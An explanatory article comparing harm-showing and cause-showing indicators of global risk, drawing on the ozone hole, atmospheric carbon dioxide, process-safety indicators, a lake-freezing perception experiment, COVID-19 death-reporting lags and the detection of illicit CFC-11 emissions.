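# Harm-showing and cause-showing indicators of global risk, and whether AI has a measure of harm

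## What separates a harm-showing indicator from a cause-showing one

An indicator of global risk is a number or image that lets people follow a danger too slow or too widespread for any one person to see. Some indicators show damage, such as the satellite map of the Antarctic ozone hole, while others show what causes it, such as the rising curve of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The difference matters for how governments and the public come to take a risk seriously. It has recently become an issue for artificial intelligence, whose best-known numbers measure what systems can do.

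Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation from the sun. NASA, the US space agency, publishes daily maps that show the least ozone in purple and blue and more ozone in yellow and red. In its image of 29 September 2006, near the yearly peak of ozone loss, purple covers most of Antarctica. A viewer who sees this dark patch over a continent needs little else to conclude that something is missing. The ozone hole is a region of very thin ozone, and NASA by convention draws its edge at 220 Dobson Units, a measure of the total ozone in a column of air. Nobody had observed a value below 220 over Antarctica before 1979, and direct measurements there tie such low values to chlorine and bromine compounds, so the area inside the edge is by definition an area of ozone loss.

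The carbon dioxide curve, by contrast, shows a cause of harm. Charles Keeling began the record on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when the air held about 315 parts per million of carbon dioxide. It now holds more than 420. The gas does not injure people who breathe it at these concentrations, but it causes damage later through heat, drought and rising seas. A viewer therefore needs some physics to know why the rising line is bad.

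A harm-showing indicator is a number or image that changes because something people value has been lost or damaged. A cause-showing indicator is a number that tracks a cause of damage and can rise before anyone is hurt.

### The chain from driving force to response

Environmental statisticians use finer categories. *Environmental indicators* (Smeets and Weterings, 1999) sets out the version used by the European Environment Agency, the European Union's environmental reporting body. This version has five steps, and in the case of ozone there is a quantity for each.

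- A driving force is a social or economic development, such as population growth or a change in what people buy. For ozone, one such quantity is the yearly sale of refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays, which for decades relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).
- A pressure is what that activity releases or uses up: here, the tonnes of CFCs that escape into the air each year.
- A state is the physical, chemical or biological condition of the environment in some area. The area of the ozone hole is a state.
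- An impact is what the changed state does to health, ecosystems or materials. Extra skin cancers are the standard example for ozone.
- A response is what society does about it, and it can act on any earlier step. The share of new refrigerators built without CFCs would measure one response to ozone loss.

The scheme descends from a framework that Anthony Friend and David Rapport devised at Statistics Canada in the 1970s to describe ecosystems under stress, according to *Frameworks for Environmental Assessment and Indicators at the EEA* (Stanners, Bosch and colleagues, 2007).

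The chain is useful but does not separate harm from cause. Smeets and Weterings class carbon dioxide emissions as a pressure but the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air as a state, which puts the Mauna Loa curve on the same step as the ozone hole. A state indicator shows harm when the state is itself a loss. The ozone hole meets that test because part of a protective layer is gone, whereas a higher concentration of carbon dioxide contributes to losses elsewhere. Impacts can also cause further impacts. In Smeets and Weterings' example, pollution warms the planet, the warming raises the sea, and the higher sea may reduce biodiversity.

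Harm figures are scarce in official use. Smeets and Weterings reviewed the state-of-the-environment reports that European countries had published by the summer of 1997. Driving forces, pressures and states appeared most often. Impacts appeared for only a few matters, such as the effects of pollutants on health, forest damage from emissions and disturbance from noise. This is probably because a ministry can measure a pollutant's concentration with an instrument, but to count the people harmed by it, the ministry has to argue that the pollutant caused the harm.

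### Leading and lagging indicators

Engineers who run refineries and chemical plants use the terms "lagging" and "leading" instead. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) begins with the reading most people find natural, in which lagging indicators measure harm directly and leading indicators measure things that come before it. If the industry kept to that reading, "lagging" would mean harm-showing and "leading" would come close to cause-showing.

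In process safety, a lagging indicator does not always show harm. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, defines leading and lagging indicators by reference to a particular safeguard. A leading indicator comes from a routine check that the safeguard is in order, such as the percentage of alarms that staff tested on schedule. A lagging indicator comes from an incident that exposed a hole in the safeguard, and the incident may be a near miss that injured nobody. The panel that investigated BP after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery used "lagging" just as loosely. Hopkins notes that the panel's recommended lagging indicator combined injuries with fires, explosions and escapes of hazardous material, and an escape can end without harm.

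The European chain follows damage from its origin in the economy to its effect on people, and includes safeguards only at the end, as responses. HSE's scheme starts with an existing hazard, such as a plant full of flammable liquid, and checks whether the barriers around it are holding. Carbon dioxide in the air is therefore not a leading indicator in HSE's sense, because measuring it tests no safeguard. A near miss is a lagging indicator in HSE's sense, even though it shows no harm. *Neither Leading Nor Lagging* (Mazri, 2024) traces some of the confusion to the terms' origin in economics, where a leading indicator anticipates a turning point in a series of figures. Safety has no agreed turning point. It may be an accident, a failed barrier or a slow change in how an organisation works, and Mazri concludes that whether an indicator leads or lags depends on how people use it.

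Two of Hopkins's observations carry over to global risks. The first is that a count of harmful events measures safety only if there are enough events to make a rate. Yearly deaths can serve as a measure for an industry, but a single site may go many years without a death, and neither those years nor the death that ends them is much evidence of whether the site is becoming more dangerous. The second is that the count must be of the right harm. The Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia had an excellent record on injuries that led to lost working time, while managing its major hazards poorly. Most injuries in such statistics come from falls and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with whether a plant will explode.

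### A difference of degree

No clean boundary separates harm-showing indicators from cause-showing ones. The ozone hole, for example, is itself damage to the atmosphere, but people value an intact ozone layer mostly because it prevents other harms, such as skin cancer. Cooper (2012), in *The DPSWR Social-Ecological Accounting Framework*, finds the same difficulty in the European agency's definitions. When fertiliser washes into water and over-enriches it, the water loses oxygen, which harms some species. Under those definitions, an analyst could classify that harm as either a state or an impact. Cooper proposes counting changes in ecosystems as part of the state and keeping the impact category, renamed "welfare", for effects on people. By that rule, the ozone hole is only a state. Others have drawn the line elsewhere. The review *DPSIR* (2016), which covers 152 studies, mostly of coasts and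 seas, counts 25 versions of the framework and reports that natural and social scientists interpret "pressure", "state" and "impact" differently.

COVID-19 indicators ranged from measures of cause to measures of harm. The reproduction number, a measure of cause, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. When it rises above one, the epidemic grows, and deaths follow weeks later. Confirmed cases measure both cause and harm, because a case is a small harm to the person who falls ill and also a source of further cases and some later deaths. Epidemiologists usually estimate the reproduction number from cases or hospital admissions, so the public learns it only after some people are sick.

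Three questions help place an indicator on such a ladder. They come from neither scheme, and the answers are often "partly".

1. Has something valued already been lost when the number moves?
2. Could the number rise with nobody hurt?
3. Can a regulated party, meaning a firm, government or person bound by a rule, lower it directly?

| Indicator | Already a loss? | Could rise with nobody hurt? | Can a regulated party lower it directly? | Where it falls |
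|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine in the stratosphere | No | Yes | No; firms can stop adding to it, and it then declines over decades | Cause-showing |
| Area of the ozone hole | Yes, of ozone | Yes, for a time; illness follows later | No; weather also changes it | Harm-showing, but short of human injury |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | No | Yes | No; emitters control only what they add | Cause-showing |
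| Deaths in disasters | Yes | No | Only in part, through warnings and building rules | Harm-showing |
| Nuclear warheads | No | Yes | Yes; their owner can dismantle them | Cause-showing |
| Strontium-90 in teeth | In part; the body holds a contaminant | Yes, if hurt means ill | No; states can stop the tests that spread it | Between the two |
| Reproduction number | No | Yes, at first | In part, by limiting contact | Cause-showing |
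| COVID-19 cases | Yes, often a mild one | Only on paper, when testing expands | In part, by limiting contact | Between, nearer to harm |
| COVID-19 deaths | Yes | No | In part, through treatment and vaccines | Harm-showing |

Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that a growing child's body takes up in place of calcium. Measuring it in a milk tooth doesn't reveal disease, but it does show that the contaminant has entered a child's body. Like the ozone hole, this contamination can be observed before anyone becomes ill from it.

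The third question, whether a rule can directly control the number, has a clear yes for only one of the nine indicators, the count of warheads. Even a cause-showing indicator can be beyond a rule's direct control. Stratospheric chlorine and atmospheric carbon dioxide are accumulated stocks, so closing a factory doesn't immediately lower either of them. A rule has to limit production or emissions instead. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, restricts how much of them countries produce and use and sets no limit on the size of the ozone hole.

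### Lag, attribution and exposure

Lag is the time between a change in the cause and its appearance in the harm figures, including any delay in reporting. For ozone the lag is very long, because some of the compounds that destroy it stay in the air for decades. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect recovery in the 2070s, more than eighty years after the treaty. Stanners and colleagues describe a smaller case in farming, where a graph of the nutrients that farms release beside the nitrate in rivers shows a delay, and so shows that nutrients already released will cause further damage.

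Attribution means establishing that a given cause produced a given harm. Skin cancer is hard to attribute to thin ozone, because people also burn on holiday and live longer than they used to. The ozone hole is easier to attribute to chemical destruction, because observers saw no ozone levels below the 220-unit line over Antarctica before 1979. But the line does not explain why the hole is bigger in some years than in others, and the hole can grow even as the chemicals that cause it decline, as happened in 2026. Chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third from its peak around 2000, according to Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026). Yet the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, a year after one of the smallest since 1992. *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), from CIRES, a research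 institute at the University of Colorado, attributes the growth to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of cold wind around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

The chlorine record suggests that the treaty is working, and it is better evidence on this question than the 2025 and 2026 maps, which on their own would suggest that the treaty was failing. The choice of harm measure also matters. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) adds that the hole, though large in area, was not as deep as other large ones.

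Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or people living on a flood plain. Deaths from floods can double because floods have worsened or because twice as many people live beside the river, and the total alone cannot distinguish the two. (The World Health Organization uses the word more narrowly in its own version of the European chain, for people's contact with a hazard in their surroundings.)

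People disagree about which of these indicators leads to political action. Some argue that visible damage moves people and governments, while a graph of causes has little effect on most of them. Others argue that measures of the cause must come first, because harm figures arrive too late and give regulators nothing to limit. A third view is that the choice of indicator matters less than whether anyone can attribute the harm, whether an affordable remedy exists and whether some institution has the power to act.

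The first two views may each hold at a different stage. Stanners and colleagues, who worked at the European agency, observed that indicators of state and impact matter most before a problem is widely recognized, and that attention shifts to pressures and driving forces once governments begin to design measures. They also observed that attention returned to impact figures later, when the measures began to cost money and people needed reminding why they were paying.

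## The view that visible damage moves people and governments

People who favour harm-showing indicators argue that viewers need some science to understand the carbon dioxide curve, and opponents can dispute that science. A loss is easier to recognise. If a lake that used to freeze every winter no longer does, the people who skated on it know what they have lost before anyone explains the cause. On this view, governments act once enough of the public can see damage, so anyone who wants action should find the damage and show it.

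### The ozone layer as a broken shield

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar developed the argument in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) by comparing the ozone hole with global warming. He assumed that most people know little science, and asked why the ozone hole nonetheless produced some public understanding and concern when global warming did not.

Part of his answer was what he called bridging metaphors, familiar images from popular culture that stand in for the science. As Vice retells the argument, the public pictured the ozone layer as a shield like the one around the spaceship in *Star Trek*. Anyone who had watched the programme knew that a ship without its shield is open to attack, so they could understand the danger from the sun's ultraviolet rays without learning any chemistry. The press used the same image. Time's *The Ozone Vanishes*, from the early 1990s, called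 the ozone layer "our shield" and described the threat as "here and now".

The danger was also personal. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist known for her work on the Antarctic ozone hole, told Science News that people understood the link between ozone loss and skin cancer. The danger affected small decisions, such as whether to put on sunscreen, so it came up in ordinary conversation. According to Ungar, a rapid series of surprising news reports kept people talking about it.

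Global warming had none of these advantages. Vice lists blankets, loaded dice, time bombs and a frog in heating water among the metaphors writers have tried for it, and says none had much cultural influence, except perhaps the greenhouse. Riley Dunlap, an environmental sociologist, drew a similar contrast in The New Republic's *What The Ozone Scare Can--and Can't--teach Us*. Scientists could map the ozone hole by computer and name skin cancer as the result, whereas warming is gradual and hard to connect with a particular hurricane. Dunlap added that nobody could literally see the hole. It became visible because researchers turned measurements into maps, so the visibility of a harm depends partly on whether anyone has tried to depict it.

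The image of the ozone hole made people widely aware of the problem but left many mistaken about its effects. Even Reason's *The Hole Story*, which treated the crisis as exaggerated, cited a poll in which 94 percent of Americans had heard that the ozone shield was thinning. According to *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, eight in ten Spaniards think the hole is the key physical cause of climate change, a link that science has never confirmed.

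Ungar's comparison also covers only two problems, and they differ in many ways besides imagery, including how hard it was to replace the chemicals or fuels responsible. Public concern also doesn't show that the image influenced the negotiators, who had begun talks on ozone before anyone published the discovery of the hole.

### Droughts, oil spills and other sudden events

Ungar (1992) had earlier argued, in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, that scientists' warnings need help from events to draw public attention. Ungar found that claims about global warming attracted little notice until the drought of summer 1988 created a scare, and that people became less receptive again once the drought faded from their minds.

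In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Organisations that benefit from existing policy can often keep a slow problem off the agenda, but this is harder when the public learns of a disaster as soon as officials do. The event also gives evidence to groups that have wanted a change for years. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, the US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within about a year and a half, having failed to agree on such a law for more than a decade.

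Birkland did not think harm alone was enough. In his account, earthquakes drew steadier attention to prevention than hurricanes did because scientists and engineers had organised to press for safer building and could use each earthquake to make their case. No comparable group had organised around hurricanes.

The 1988 drought is a less clear example than Ungar's account suggests. A National Academies review of opinion polls reports that public concern about global environmental problems, especially global warming, rose significantly in the second half of the 1980s. A Roper poll found relatively high concern in December 1987 and January 1988, months before the drought. The drought may have sped up a change that was already under way.

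A focusing event also differs from an indicator in that it happens once, while an indicator is a series that people can consult for years. For someone who wants to keep attention on a slow danger, the question is whether a harm-showing series can have some of an event's effect on people and governments.

### An experiment with a lake that stops freezing

The best experimental evidence comes from *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell and colleagues at Princeton University. They write that they had long hoped governments would act decisively once the effects of climate change became undeniable, but that the response so far has been closer to that of the proverbial frog in slowly heating water. They cite a survey in which many Floridians failed to detect temperature increases over five years, and in which political affiliation and personal beliefs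 shaped people's sense of risk more than the temperature did. They also cite a 2024 study by Wappenhans and colleagues which, according to its title, found that extreme weather does not increase political parties' attention to the environment.

The idea for the experiment began when Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, learned that the lake in Princeton had not frozen over for several years in a row. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, describes how she searched newspaper archives and talked to long-term residents, who missed the skating. The town had escaped floods and wildfires, but its residents had noticed this change.

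For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 799 Americans online and kept 766 after attention checks. Everyone read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and skating on the lake. One group then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other group saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each winter over the same period. The researchers generated the graphs in 18 pairs, and both graphs in a pair had the same correlation with time, so neither had a stronger trend.

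Participants rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The average was 6.6 for the temperature graph and 7.5 for the lake graph. People who saw the lake graph even thought the temperature had changed more (7.3) than people who saw the temperature graph did (6.6). A replication with 440 people again found a higher impact rating for the lake graph. So did a version with 301 people in which the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures. That result makes it unlikely that viewers of the temperature graph had simply missed the rise.

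The published article, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), agrees with the manuscript on these points. It reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), which is about what the manuscript's averages imply. *Graphs that make the frog jump*, a summary of the article by SciComm Bites, gives the same ratings of 6.6 and 7.5. This is a moderate effect, and the two groups' ratings overlap heavily.

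#### Why the lake graph looks more alarming

Liu and colleagues suspected that people saw a sudden break in the lake graph, even though the data were built so that the chance of freezing fell at a steady rate. In a further experiment with 398 people, they asked whether the graph contained a changepoint, meaning a pronounced departure from the usual pattern. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73 percent said yes, compared with 56 percent of those who saw the temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the change. People who saw a break rated the effect of climate change higher than those who did not, at 7.65 against 6.7. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers could not assign people to see a break. Someone already worried about the climate might both see one and give a high rating.

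The researchers then checked whether an ideal statistician would make the same mistake. Their model calculates how likely it is that the break came at year *i*, using Bayes' rule:

P(break at *i* | data) ∝ P(data | break at *i*) × P(break at *i*)

The model starts with every year equally likely to be *i*, the year of the change. In the model, the lake's chance of freezing has one fixed value up to year *i* and another afterwards, while temperature readings scatter around one average up to year *i* and around another afterwards, with the same amount of scatter throughout. Fitting the model finds the year that makes the observed data most probable.

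When the researchers ran the model on 30 pairs of gradually changing series, its probabilities were more concentrated on a few years for the lake data than for the temperatures. The model can account for a slow drift in temperature as ordinary scatter, because a warm winter late in the series might be part of the trend or just chance variation. It has no separate allowance for scatter in yes-or-no data such as the lake series, so it attributes a run of unfrozen winters to a change in the chance of freezing. When the researchers set the model to assume much less scatter in the temperatures than there really was, it found sharper breaks there too.

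The model assumes that one break exists and estimates only where it is, so it cannot conclude that the change was gradual. It shows why yes-or-no data make a false break look convincing. It also shows a drawback of the display, which is that part of the extra alarm comes from a wrong belief about how the change happened.

#### Harm or format

The researchers' last main experiment used real records from five lakes, with 247 participants. The impact ratings were 7.76 for freezing and 6.71 for temperature. The researchers chose the five lakes with the strongest freezing trends among those they considered, and used temperatures recorded nearby. The temperature graphs may therefore have had weaker trends, which would explain some of the gap. The first experiment is a better test because it used matched pairs.

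Even the matched pairs changed two things at once. Temperature is close to a cause-showing measure and varies continuously, while freezing shows a loss and is recorded as yes or no. Either difference could explain the higher rating. To separate their effects, an experimenter would need to test all four combinations below.

| | In degrees or amounts | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Average winter temperature: in all the main experiments | Winter above or below 29°F: in a side experiment |
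| Loss | Days of ice each winter: in none of the experiments | Lake froze or did not: in all the main experiments |

The side experiment, with 200 people, comes closest to an answer. Everyone saw the same yes-or-no data, but some graphs were labeled "Froze" and "Did not freeze" while others marked winters as above or below 29°F. The two sets of labels produced similar ratings when the trend was clear, but the emotional wording explained part of the effect when it was unclear. This suggests that the yes-or-no format accounts for much of the effect and that the content matters most when the data are ambiguous. However, an experiment of this size could easily have missed a small difference between the labels.

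Press reports explained the effect more simply. Gizmodo's headline credited "loss", and the British Psychological Society quoted Liu on the end of ice hockey and white Christmases. If the format produces most of the effect, a cause-showing indicator could achieve much of it by marking each year as above or below a limit. The researchers come close to suggesting this when they recommend defining a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions.

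There is some evidence that a striking display of temperature can alarm people too, and can mislead them. *Warming stripes* are graphics without numbers that show each year as a coloured bar, from blue for cool to red for hot. In *Know Your Stripes?*, people who saw such a graphic for the first time gave higher and less accurate estimates of past and future temperatures.

All these ratings measure how affected a town seems, not whether anyone would vote differently or pay for a remedy. Liu and colleagues say future work should study action. Asking about impact may also favour the lake, because a town that has lost its skating has obviously been affected, whatever the viewer thinks should be done.

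### Deaths and shop visits in 2020

The pandemic offers evidence about behaviour. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) studied why Americans stopped going to shops in spring 2020. Governments had ordered people to stay at home, but fear might have kept them away anyway.

The two economists used location records from about 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million businesses. They compared businesses in the same commuting area that were under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had stay-at-home orders, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the border in Iowa, did not. People in the same commuting area share much of the same news and fears, so the difference in visits between the two sides is a fair estimate of the order's effect.

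Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and legal orders explained only 7 of those points. *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (2021), the journal version, gives the same figures. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect. Customers also avoided crowded places more than quiet ones. At the lowest point, the busiest fifth of businesses had lost over 70 percent of their traffic, compared with about 45 percent for the quietest fifth.

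Visits fell further in counties that reported more COVID-19 deaths, even within the same commuting area. If that relationship held nationally, the rise in deaths would correspond to a fall in activity of around 30 percent, or half of the total decline. Goolsbee and Syverson later extended the analysis to January 2021 and again found fewer visits where local deaths were higher. Deaths in the previous two weeks mattered most in summer 2020, while cumulative deaths mattered most the following winter.

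This is weaker evidence that harm moves people than it appears, because neither the working paper nor the update includes case counts in any regression. A county with many deaths usually also has many cases and crowded hospitals, and its residents may know people who are ill. Any of these could have kept customers at home. The result shows that people responded to the severity of the local outbreak, which the economists measured by deaths.

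Other studies agree only in part. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* reviews several US studies that also found small effects from legal measures. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, used different methods to study economic growth in 42 countries. Death rates played an important role in some of their models, while the strictness of lockdowns mattered more in others. Evidence of private caution also falls short of establishing the view, since a person can avoid restaurants without wanting the government to close them.

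In a German experiment on support for policy, Fuest, Immel and colleagues (2021, *Does Expert Information Affect Citizens' Attitudes toward Corona Policies?*) surveyed roughly 30,000 people in June 2020 and gave randomly chosen groups different facts. One group learned that 210 of every 1,000 people over 70 who had tested positive had died, and it became more supportive of strict measures. The corresponding figures for the whole population (46 in 1,000) and for people under 70 (8 in 1,000) had no significant effect on average. All three messages carried the same warning that hospitals might be overwhelmed, so the warning alone cannot explain why only one message had a significant effect.

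People's prior beliefs probably do explain it. The median respondent thought that 7 in 1,000 infected people over 70 died, and the true figure was thirty times higher. The effects came entirely from people who had underestimated the danger. A harm figure can also reassure people. In a US experiment by Abel and colleagues, which Fuest and colleagues describe, participants had overestimated their own risk of dying, and those who learned the real figure spent less time finding out how to protect others.

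Another group in the German survey read that the lockdown was costing an estimated 57 billion euros a week and that 400,000 more people were unemployed than a year before. Support for the measures fell. Lost jobs are also harm, so visible damage favours whichever side can show more of it or show it first, which is not always the side arguing for precaution.

Fuest and colleagues did not show any group case counts, so their experiment cannot compare the effect of seeing deaths with that of seeing cases either. A direct test would show some people the deaths from an outbreak and others the infections from the same outbreak, using the same kind of graph, and ask both groups which restrictions they would accept. The closest experiment in their review, by Akesson and colleagues, looked at beliefs about how infectious the virus was. People who believed it was more infectious were less willing to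 keep their distance.

### Large tolls and single victims

The main objection to relying on death counts comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who has argued for decades that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The first death in a disaster may shock people, but they barely notice the difference between 87 deaths and 88, and at larger scales their concern may even shrink. In a 1997 experiment by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people valued aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp less when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. If Slovic is right, a harm-showing indicator could lose its power to move people just as the harm becomes enormous.

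The shopping data are compatible with this but do not test it. Goolsbee and Syverson entered deaths into their equations on a roughly logarithmic scale because a few counties had very many deaths and many had none. They therefore assumed that a rise from 10 deaths to 20 has about the same effect as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000, and they did not compare this scale with one on which every death counts equally. On their central estimate, each doubling of a county's deaths was associated with about 2 percent fewer visits.

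Defenders of indicators that show visible damage reply that people respond strongly to single events and to victims with names. Slovic's own research supports them. In 2007, he, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that donors gave about twice as much to a named seven-year-old girl in Mali as to an appeal that described hunger among millions. Adding the statistics to her story reduced donations. In September 2015, a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned on the way to Greece, caused a surge of donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for refugees. Hundreds of thousands of deaths in the war had not caused such a surge. Donations fell within weeks, much as interest in global warming had faded after the 1988 drought.

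The reply preserves the emotional force of harm but gives up measurement. A photograph of one child does not change when the toll doubles, and a danger that produces no such photograph may get no attention at all. The lake graph and the German death rate avoid some of this difficulty, because neither depends on anyone feeling the size of a large total. Each winter on the graph is one loss that a skater can remember, and 210 deaths in 1,000 infections describes the risk to one elderly person, who for many respondents was probably a parent.

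## The view that measures of the cause must come first

Even a well-chosen death rate can be measured only after people have died. People who favour cause-showing indicators argue that this is too late for a danger that grows quickly or lasts for decades, because by the time the damage is visible, much more is on the way and some may be permanent. Their argument is strongest where the first serious harm could be too great to recover from, as in a nuclear war or, some researchers fear, with AI.

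A government also can't tell from harm figures what to change. If skin cancer rises, the government can't tell from the rise whether to restrict refrigerants, sunbeds or neither. A government that knows how many tonnes of a gas its factories release can set a limit, check whether the factories keep to it and lower it later.

### How far an epidemic grows before the deaths appear

Suppose that infections double every 3 days and that people who die do so 21 days after infection. Infections double seven times in those 21 days, so when the first deaths register, infections have already grown by a factor of 2^7 = 128. For anything that grows at a steady exponential rate, the general formula is:

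growth during the lag = 2^(L/d)

Here L is the lag and d is the doubling time, both in the same units. Any delay in reporting a death adds to L. The table uses illustrative numbers, and its last column assumes that officials take six more days to record each death.

| Infections double every | Growth over a 21-day lag | Growth over a 27-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 128 times | 512 times |
| 7 days | 8 times | about 14 times |
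| 30 days | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |

The harm from waiting depends on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time. A three-week lag is disastrous in the first row and tolerable in the last. If one infected person in 125 dies, about 125 people had probably caught the virus three weeks before the first death. With a three-day doubling time, about 16,000 people have caught it by the day of that death.

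A three-day doubling time is close to what happened early in the pandemic. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, note that between 26 and 29 March 2020 the death toll rose from 1,050 to 2,191 in the United States and from 463 to 1,019 in Britain. Britain had begun a national lockdown two days before this period. Because deaths lag infections, its deaths that week came from infections caught before the lockdown and could not show whether it was working.

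The formula assumes that nothing slows the growth. In practice people often become cautious before the deaths occur, so the formula shows how much worse waiting makes the outcome when people react only to deaths.

### Deaths that seemed to fall in Miami

In June 2020, delay made daily COVID-19 deaths in Miami-Dade County, Florida, seem to decline when they were rising. Williams, Bursac and colleagues (2021), who advised local officials that year, describe the episode in *Lessons Learned From Miami-Dade County's COVID-19 Epidemic*. Cases and hospital admissions were rising sharply, so commentators published explanations of the apparent contradiction, and officials worried that the public would think the virus had become less deadly.

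Deaths were in fact rising, and so many needed certification that reports ran more than six weeks late. The state's dashboard plotted each death on the day it occurred. Such a graph is accurate in the long run, but its most recent weeks look low until the late reports come in. To explain this to officials and journalists, Williams and colleagues graphed the county's deaths up to 1 July twice, using the state's figures from that day and from three months later. They also left the unreliable recent weeks off their own graphs.

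Measures closer to the cause gave earlier warning. The share of tests that came back positive peaked in early July, almost a month before the number of patients in hospital did. Officials treated the rise in that share during June as reason enough to start enforcing a public mask rule on 2 July. If they had relied on the death figures, they would have seen a decline.

But the share of positive tests had problems too. County officials did not have the definitions behind the data and announced a rate of 33.5 percent for 9 July, when the correct figure was 20.2 percent. The national press repeated the mistake. An indicator of the cause also gives early warning only if someone collects it promptly. In Spain's first wave, according to *Reporting delays* (2023), the usual order was reversed in most regions, and reported deaths peaked more than a week before reported infectious cases, probably because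 the two series had different delays.

Statisticians can partly correct for late reports by "nowcasting", which uses the pattern of past delays to estimate how many recent deaths are still missing. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) applies the method to Brazil, where the national database took ten weeks to record over 90 percent of deaths. The correction is harder when the delays change. Gutiérrez, Rubli and Tavares (2020) found that delays in Mexico were longer and more uneven than in England, and that they depended more on the number of deaths. If reports slow down as deaths rise, as they did in Miami-Dade, the figures become less reliable as the harm grows.

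### A Mexican experiment with late death reports

In *Information and behavioral responses during a pandemic*, the same economists, Gutierrez, Rubli and Tavares (2021), used administrative data and an online survey to test whether these delays affect what people believe and do. They concluded that behaviour depends considerably on which date a government uses to count deaths.

The economists recruited 1,022 people through Twitter and their university's mailing list in May and June 2020, according to the working-paper version in *Covid Economics* (2020). Everyone saw a graph of Mexico's cumulative COVID-19 deaths from 22 March to 15 May. The graph counted each death on the day the government reported it for 508 people, and on the day it happened for the other 514. Reports came an average of about six days late, and the first graph understated the toll by an average of 41 percent. The second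 graph avoided a false decline like Miami-Dade's because it stopped 12 days before the latest data, which gave late reports time to arrive.

People who saw deaths by date of occurrence were 5.5 percentage points less likely to expect that, four weeks later, they would be leaving home three or more times a week. In the whole sample, 35 percent expected this. They were also 3.3 points more likely to think that a gathering of 100 people in the coming week carried a high risk of infection, although 90 percent of the whole sample thought so. Their plans for the coming week were no different. As in the German survey, the effects came mainly from people who had underestimated the epidemic beforehand, among whom the difference in plans for four weeks later was 8.9 points.

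The evidence is suggestive at best. In the full sample, only one of the six main outcomes, plans for four weeks later, was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Participants were mostly young, educated and well off, and the survey recorded intentions. Both groups also saw death figures, so the comparison is between late and prompt harm figures. The result supports the complaint about lag, but it also suggests that an up-to-date harm-showing indicator can make people more careful.

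The economists modelled how the delay might affect an epidemic. In their model, people decide each day how much time to spend outside the home based on the risk of infection they perceive. When people know the current risk, daily deaths peak at 1,069 on day 102. When their information is six days old, the peak is 1,138 on day 83, and when it is nine days old, 1,324 on day 76. People with old information react too slowly and later have to stay at home more.

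In this model, a six-day delay raises the peak by only about 6 percent. That is much less than unchecked doubling would produce, because people begin to cut back as soon as they perceive some risk. However, the model delays information about the risk of infection. People who judged the risk from deaths would be reacting to infections that occurred several weeks earlier.

### How air measurements revealed a banned gas

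The best case for watching the cause comes from the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. It required countries to stop producing CFC-11, a chlorofluorocarbon used in insulating foam, by 2010. Countries had reported close to zero production since 2006.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) compared this record with measurements of the air at remote sites. The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a constant rate from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast, and this slowdown was the warning sign. Nature removes about 2 percent of the gas from the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018), so the concentration can keep falling even while someone is releasing more.

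Scientists can work out emissions from such a record by simple bookkeeping:

yearly emissions = yearly removal − yearly fall in the amount in the air

If the air loses less CFC-11 than nature removes, new emissions must have made up the difference. Some emissions were expected because old foam leaks the gas for years, but those should have been shrinking. Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, since 2012, an increase of about 25 percent. Using more detailed simulations, they confirmed that emissions had gone up, though changes in the stratosphere might account for as much as half of the apparent increase. The increase did not seem to come from past production, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

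The production reports were also a measure of the cause, and they had shown nothing wrong. A regulated party can misreport the numbers it supplies, but it has much less influence over what an instrument on a remote mountain or coast detects, so the air record could serve as an independent check.

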